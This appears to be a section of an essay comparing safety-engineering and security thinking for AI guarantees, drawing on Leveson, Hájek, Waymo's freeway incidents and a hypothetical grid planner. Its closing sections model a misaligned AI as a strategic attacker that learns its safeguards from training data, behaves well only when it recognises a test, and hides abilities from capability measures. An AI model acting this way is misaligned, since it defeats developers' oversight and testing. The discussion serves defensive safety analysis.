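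Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, defended a position between Pope's and Yudkowsky's in a discussion of Pace (2019), *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*. Pace argued that anyone who builds powerful optimizers must become a security expert, and that partial insight into a system may not help. He compared partial insight to prison staff being able to watch inmates in only one office block. The inmates do useful work there but dig their escape tunnel from the next block.

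Shah replied that security is so difficult that developers should try never to create a powerful adversary. They could make AI more capable in small steps and use each trustworthy generation to help build the next, so that nobody faces an optimizer far stronger than everything on their own side. Developers would then need a very low rate of random failures, a familiar requirement in safety engineering, because a random failure during training could produce the adversary.

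Soares and Yudkowsky also want to avoid creating an adversary. Soares calls trying to outwit arbitrarily intelligent opponents "a losing game". They expect avoiding an adversary to be much harder than Shah expects, and they want designs that remain safe if capability rises faster than anyone planned. Shah agrees that such designs would be better, but thinks they would take more time, which developers may not have.

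### Safety engineering that includes attackers

Not all safety engineering treats hazards as independent of the design, though the return-period formula does. In *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity* (2019), MIT engineer Nancy Leveson defines an accident broadly enough to include intentional losses. She defines a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss under "worst-case environmental conditions". Neither definition includes frequency.

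Leveson and William Young have adapted her method of hazard analysis to cover deliberate attacks. Analysts start from the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. They ask when each command would be unsafe. The cleaning robot's controller, for example, might send "forward" one tile from the nursery, fail to send "stop", send it too late, or release the brakes too soon. The analysts look for causes only after identifying these unsafe commands. A broken distance sensor and one that somebody has covered with tape can both lead to the same wrong "forward", and one independent check on the distance may prevent it in both cases.

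Leveson and Young think security specialists spend too much effort guessing who might attack and too little on the weaknesses, which they can control. Yudkowsky gives similar advice in his dialogue, using the example of a programmer who worries that thieves might read a file of passwords. An ordinary programmer hides the file, or encrypts it and hides the key. The expert in the dialogue would store only a *hash* of each password, the output of a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. The computer can still check a password by hashing it and comparing the results, but a thief who reads the file doesn't learn the passwords. The programmer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the file.

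So the best practice in both safety and security is to remove assumptions, whether an attacker or an accident might violate them. This weakens the case for learning from security rather than safety, but not the narrower claim that failure rates from ordinary operation are a poor guide to the failures that a search will find.

Leveson's method also has limits. Two causes of the same unsafe command may cost very different amounts to prevent, and whoever sets the budget still has to estimate how often sensors break or what a saboteur can do. She and Young also concede that nobody can prove a list of causes complete, so the list, like a world model, may omit something.

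### What security experience leaves out

Even if failure rates are a poor guide to AI guarantees, security experience may be a poor guide too. Most of it comes from systems whose owners can recover from some successful attacks. Banks refund stolen money, and software companies release fixes after someone finds a flaw. When thieves found a way around the PINs of the large British bank, it lost some money, changed its procedures and continued to serve its customers.

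Security also depends on deterrence. Most people who could break a window do not, partly because they might go to prison. The success of locks against human burglars is therefore partly due to police and courts. The threat of punishment would not deter a planner that compares a million schedules, so only the locks would still work against it.

The usual opponents in computer security are also weak. In *Mickens on Security*, Schneier quotes the computer scientist James Mickens's joke that everybody faces either Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, or "not-Mossad". A good password and some caution with email will probably be enough against not-Mossad. If most security practice works mainly against not-Mossad, it offers little reassurance against a search for weaknesses by an AI system more capable than its designers.

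Finally, security engineers rarely work where the first failure is also the last. Soares borrows a different comparison for that problem, the space probe. Engineers can send a probe new software only if its antenna, receiver and update program all work. He describes how NASA has had three independent teams write the same program and let the probe act on a majority vote. If each version gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, independently, at least two are wrong with probability

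$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003,$$

or about once in 3,400 times. Space doesn't search for an input on which two of the three versions fail, but an attacker would.

NASA's software engineers have had to get things right the first time, though usually without opponents, as Arbital acknowledges. Security engineers have worked against opponents but could usually try again if they failed. The people who guard nuclear weapons may have the most experience of having to succeed the first time against an opponent, but they publish little about it.

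### Choosing a reference class

A *reference class* is the set of past cases that people use to judge how a new case will turn out. An AI guarantee belongs to many reference classes, each with its own failure rate. These include engineering calculations, computer-checked proofs, software under attack and first attempts at a new technology.

The philosopher Alan Hájek distinguishes two problems in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007). One, which he calls metaphysical, is how to identify the real probability that this guarantee fails if each reference class gives a different answer. He thinks this problem disappears once people accept that every probability is relative to some condition. The probability of failure given that a system has a proof differs from the probability given that it has a proof and faces a determined attacker, and both can be correct.

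The other problem is epistemological. Someone deciding whether to switch the system on needs one number, or at least a range, and must choose which condition to use. Hájek concedes that this problem remains.

A narrower reference class is usually more relevant but has fewer cases. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 certified control systems have failed, a rate of 0.1%. Twenty of these systems faced a determined attacker, and three of those failed. That is a rate of 15%, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 38%. For a system that will have an attacker, this rough range is still much more useful than the exact 0.1%, because an attacker changes how failures happen.

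The five premises are better understood as a reason for choosing one reference class over another, since they can't supply a failure rate for AI guarantees. According to these premises, whether something searches for the model's errors matters more than whether the system is made of steel or software, or whether anyone intends harm. Pope replies, in effect, that machine learning differs so much from other fields that no existing class is a good match. That may be true, but it doesn't favour optimism over pessimism. Pope partly avoids this difficulty by using children and today's chatbots as his own reference class, but that choice raises the same question of what they share with more capable systems.

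### Driverless cars and closed freeways

Waymo's driverless cars have one of the best safety records of any AI system that acts in the physical world. Waymo says they had travelled 271 million miles without a driver by June 2026 and had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which used a different measure and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

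Rain, potholes and inattentive drivers don't seek out the weaknesses in Waymo's software, so crash rates are a good guide to how safe the cars are in the conditions in which they drove. Freeway construction turned out to differ from those conditions. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and suspended them in May 2026. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 incidents in which cars drove into closed construction zones and a recall of about 4,000 vehicles. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that freeway rides began to return on 29 July.

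On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another car tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), and the company then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

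The 82% reduction is compatible with the ban. A car that drives through a closed work zone without hitting anybody does not add to the count of injury crashes, and even a poor record of freeway crashes might barely change the average. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 million of the 271 million miles were on freeways and that the cars crashed there at twice the human rate of 3.8 per million miles. They would have had 38 crashes on freeways, and if they had the other 147 on city streets, the overall reduction would still be 82%. California's regulator sensibly treated freeways, in effect, as a separate reference class.

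Search may explain a small part of this. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, gives two reasons why a car might enter a construction zone at speed. The car might fail to recognise the zone, a gap it meets by chance. Or it might give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In that case its planner compares two dangers and picks the wrong one, as planners do when a model underrates a harm.

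Nothing adapted to the July repair, so it probably failed to prevent the November incidents because it covered too few situations. Waymo can use ordinary safety methods to look for the situations the repair missed, by measuring freeways separately and testing many layouts of cones and signs. Attackers are a smaller but real concern. In 2023 activists in San Francisco found they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet.

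### A planner certified to run a power grid

A hypothetical planner decides every five minutes which power stations run and how much electricity each transmission line carries. It picks the cheapest schedule that a verifier approves. A proof shows that any approved schedule keeps every line within its limit, even if any one line fails.

The proof relies on a table of 500 line limits, five of which are wrong. The table lists those five lines at 130 megawatts, but they overheat above 100. Nobody noticed because human operators normally loaded lines to about 60% of their listed limits, which is 78 megawatts for these five. The planner loads them to 110 or 120 megawatts whenever that saves fuel, because the proof permits it. Decades without an overload on those lines are therefore no evidence that they will be safe in the first week with the planner.

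The first four premises hold here, although the planner has no enemy and is not meant to cause a blackout. As with the cleaning robot, the most important errors are those that make bad plans score well, in this case limits that are too high.

The engineers could keep every line below 75% of its listed limit. That would hold the five bad lines to 97.5 megawatts, but it would also waste a quarter of the capacity of the other 495. A less wasteful method is to measure the lines that most affect the schedule first. Most planners of this kind can calculate how much money an extra megawatt on each line would save, and an error in the limits of the lines with the highest savings would change the schedule most. If only 20 of the 500 lines ever restrict the schedule, those 20 matter most. The engineers should also measure lines that would restrict the schedule if their listed limits were lower, because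 an inflated limit can hide how much the schedule depends on it.

This is a security method because it looks for the errors a search would use, but it needs no guards or secrecy. For storms and falling trees, the operators can still use how often these events happen. They need a separate analysis for saboteurs, who could wait for the hottest day of the year, when power lines can carry the least current, and then cut the most important one.

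The practice of repairing systems after a failure also transfers reasonably well to the grid. A blackout can kill people, but operators can restart the grid, correct the table and run the planner under tighter limits. They could not do this if the planner could prevent them from changing it.

### A system with aims of its own

Suppose the system is much more capable than the grid planner, and its developers don't know whether its aims match theirs. If they do match, the main danger is the same as with the grid planner, that planning will make the errors in its model worse. If they don't, the system may be a strategic attacker. It could know how its safeguards work from documents in its training data, and it could wait for a good opportunity.

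Pope, Shah, Soares and Yudkowsky agree that a security mindset is right for a system that is working against its developers, and Pope says so explicitly. They disagree about how likely developers are to build such a system and how soon anyone would notice.

Tests of behaviour may not settle whether an AI system has good aims. Suppose its developers think there is a 10% chance that it has different aims, and they run 20 tests. A system with good aims passes them all. A system with different aims passes a test only when it recognises that it is being tested. If it has a 50% chance of recognising each test, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing all 20, so a perfect result would be very strong evidence of good aims. If it has a 99% chance of recognising each test, it has about an 82% chance of passing all 20, and a perfect result lowers the developers' estimate only from 10% to about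 8%.

Whether the system can tell a test from real use matters more here than the number of tests. Accident investigators don't have this problem, because being watched does not change how a cracked fuselage performs in a water tank. The closest cases in security are employees who secretly work for somebody else. Organisations deal with them by limiting what any one person can do, for example by requiring two people to open a vault. A two-person rule works less well if both parties are copies of the same AI system.

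Developers don't have to be sure an adversary exists before they plan for one. In the example of the three sites and 40 units of protection, hedging was worthwhile once the chance of a strategic threat exceeded 23%. The threshold would be lower if the possible loss were larger or hedging required less sacrifice. A 10% chance could easily justify limits on what the system can reach, even though the limits would probably prove unnecessary.

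Yudkowsky applies the lesson of the password file to such a system. When someone told him that an AI system was unlikely to gain ability quickly enough to need a safeguard overnight, he answered that the design should not depend on that guess. The developers could measure the system's improvement and have it stop at a set limit until a person approves more. It should also use only methods that people have approved, so that nobody has to react in time to forbid a new one.

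This removes an assumption about speed, but the pause works only if the measure of improvement detects every gain that matters. A system with different aims would have a reason to improve in ways the measure misses. Developers can test for this by training a system to hide its abilities and checking whether the measure still detects them. The result would be most reliable for systems no better at hiding their abilities than the one they trained.
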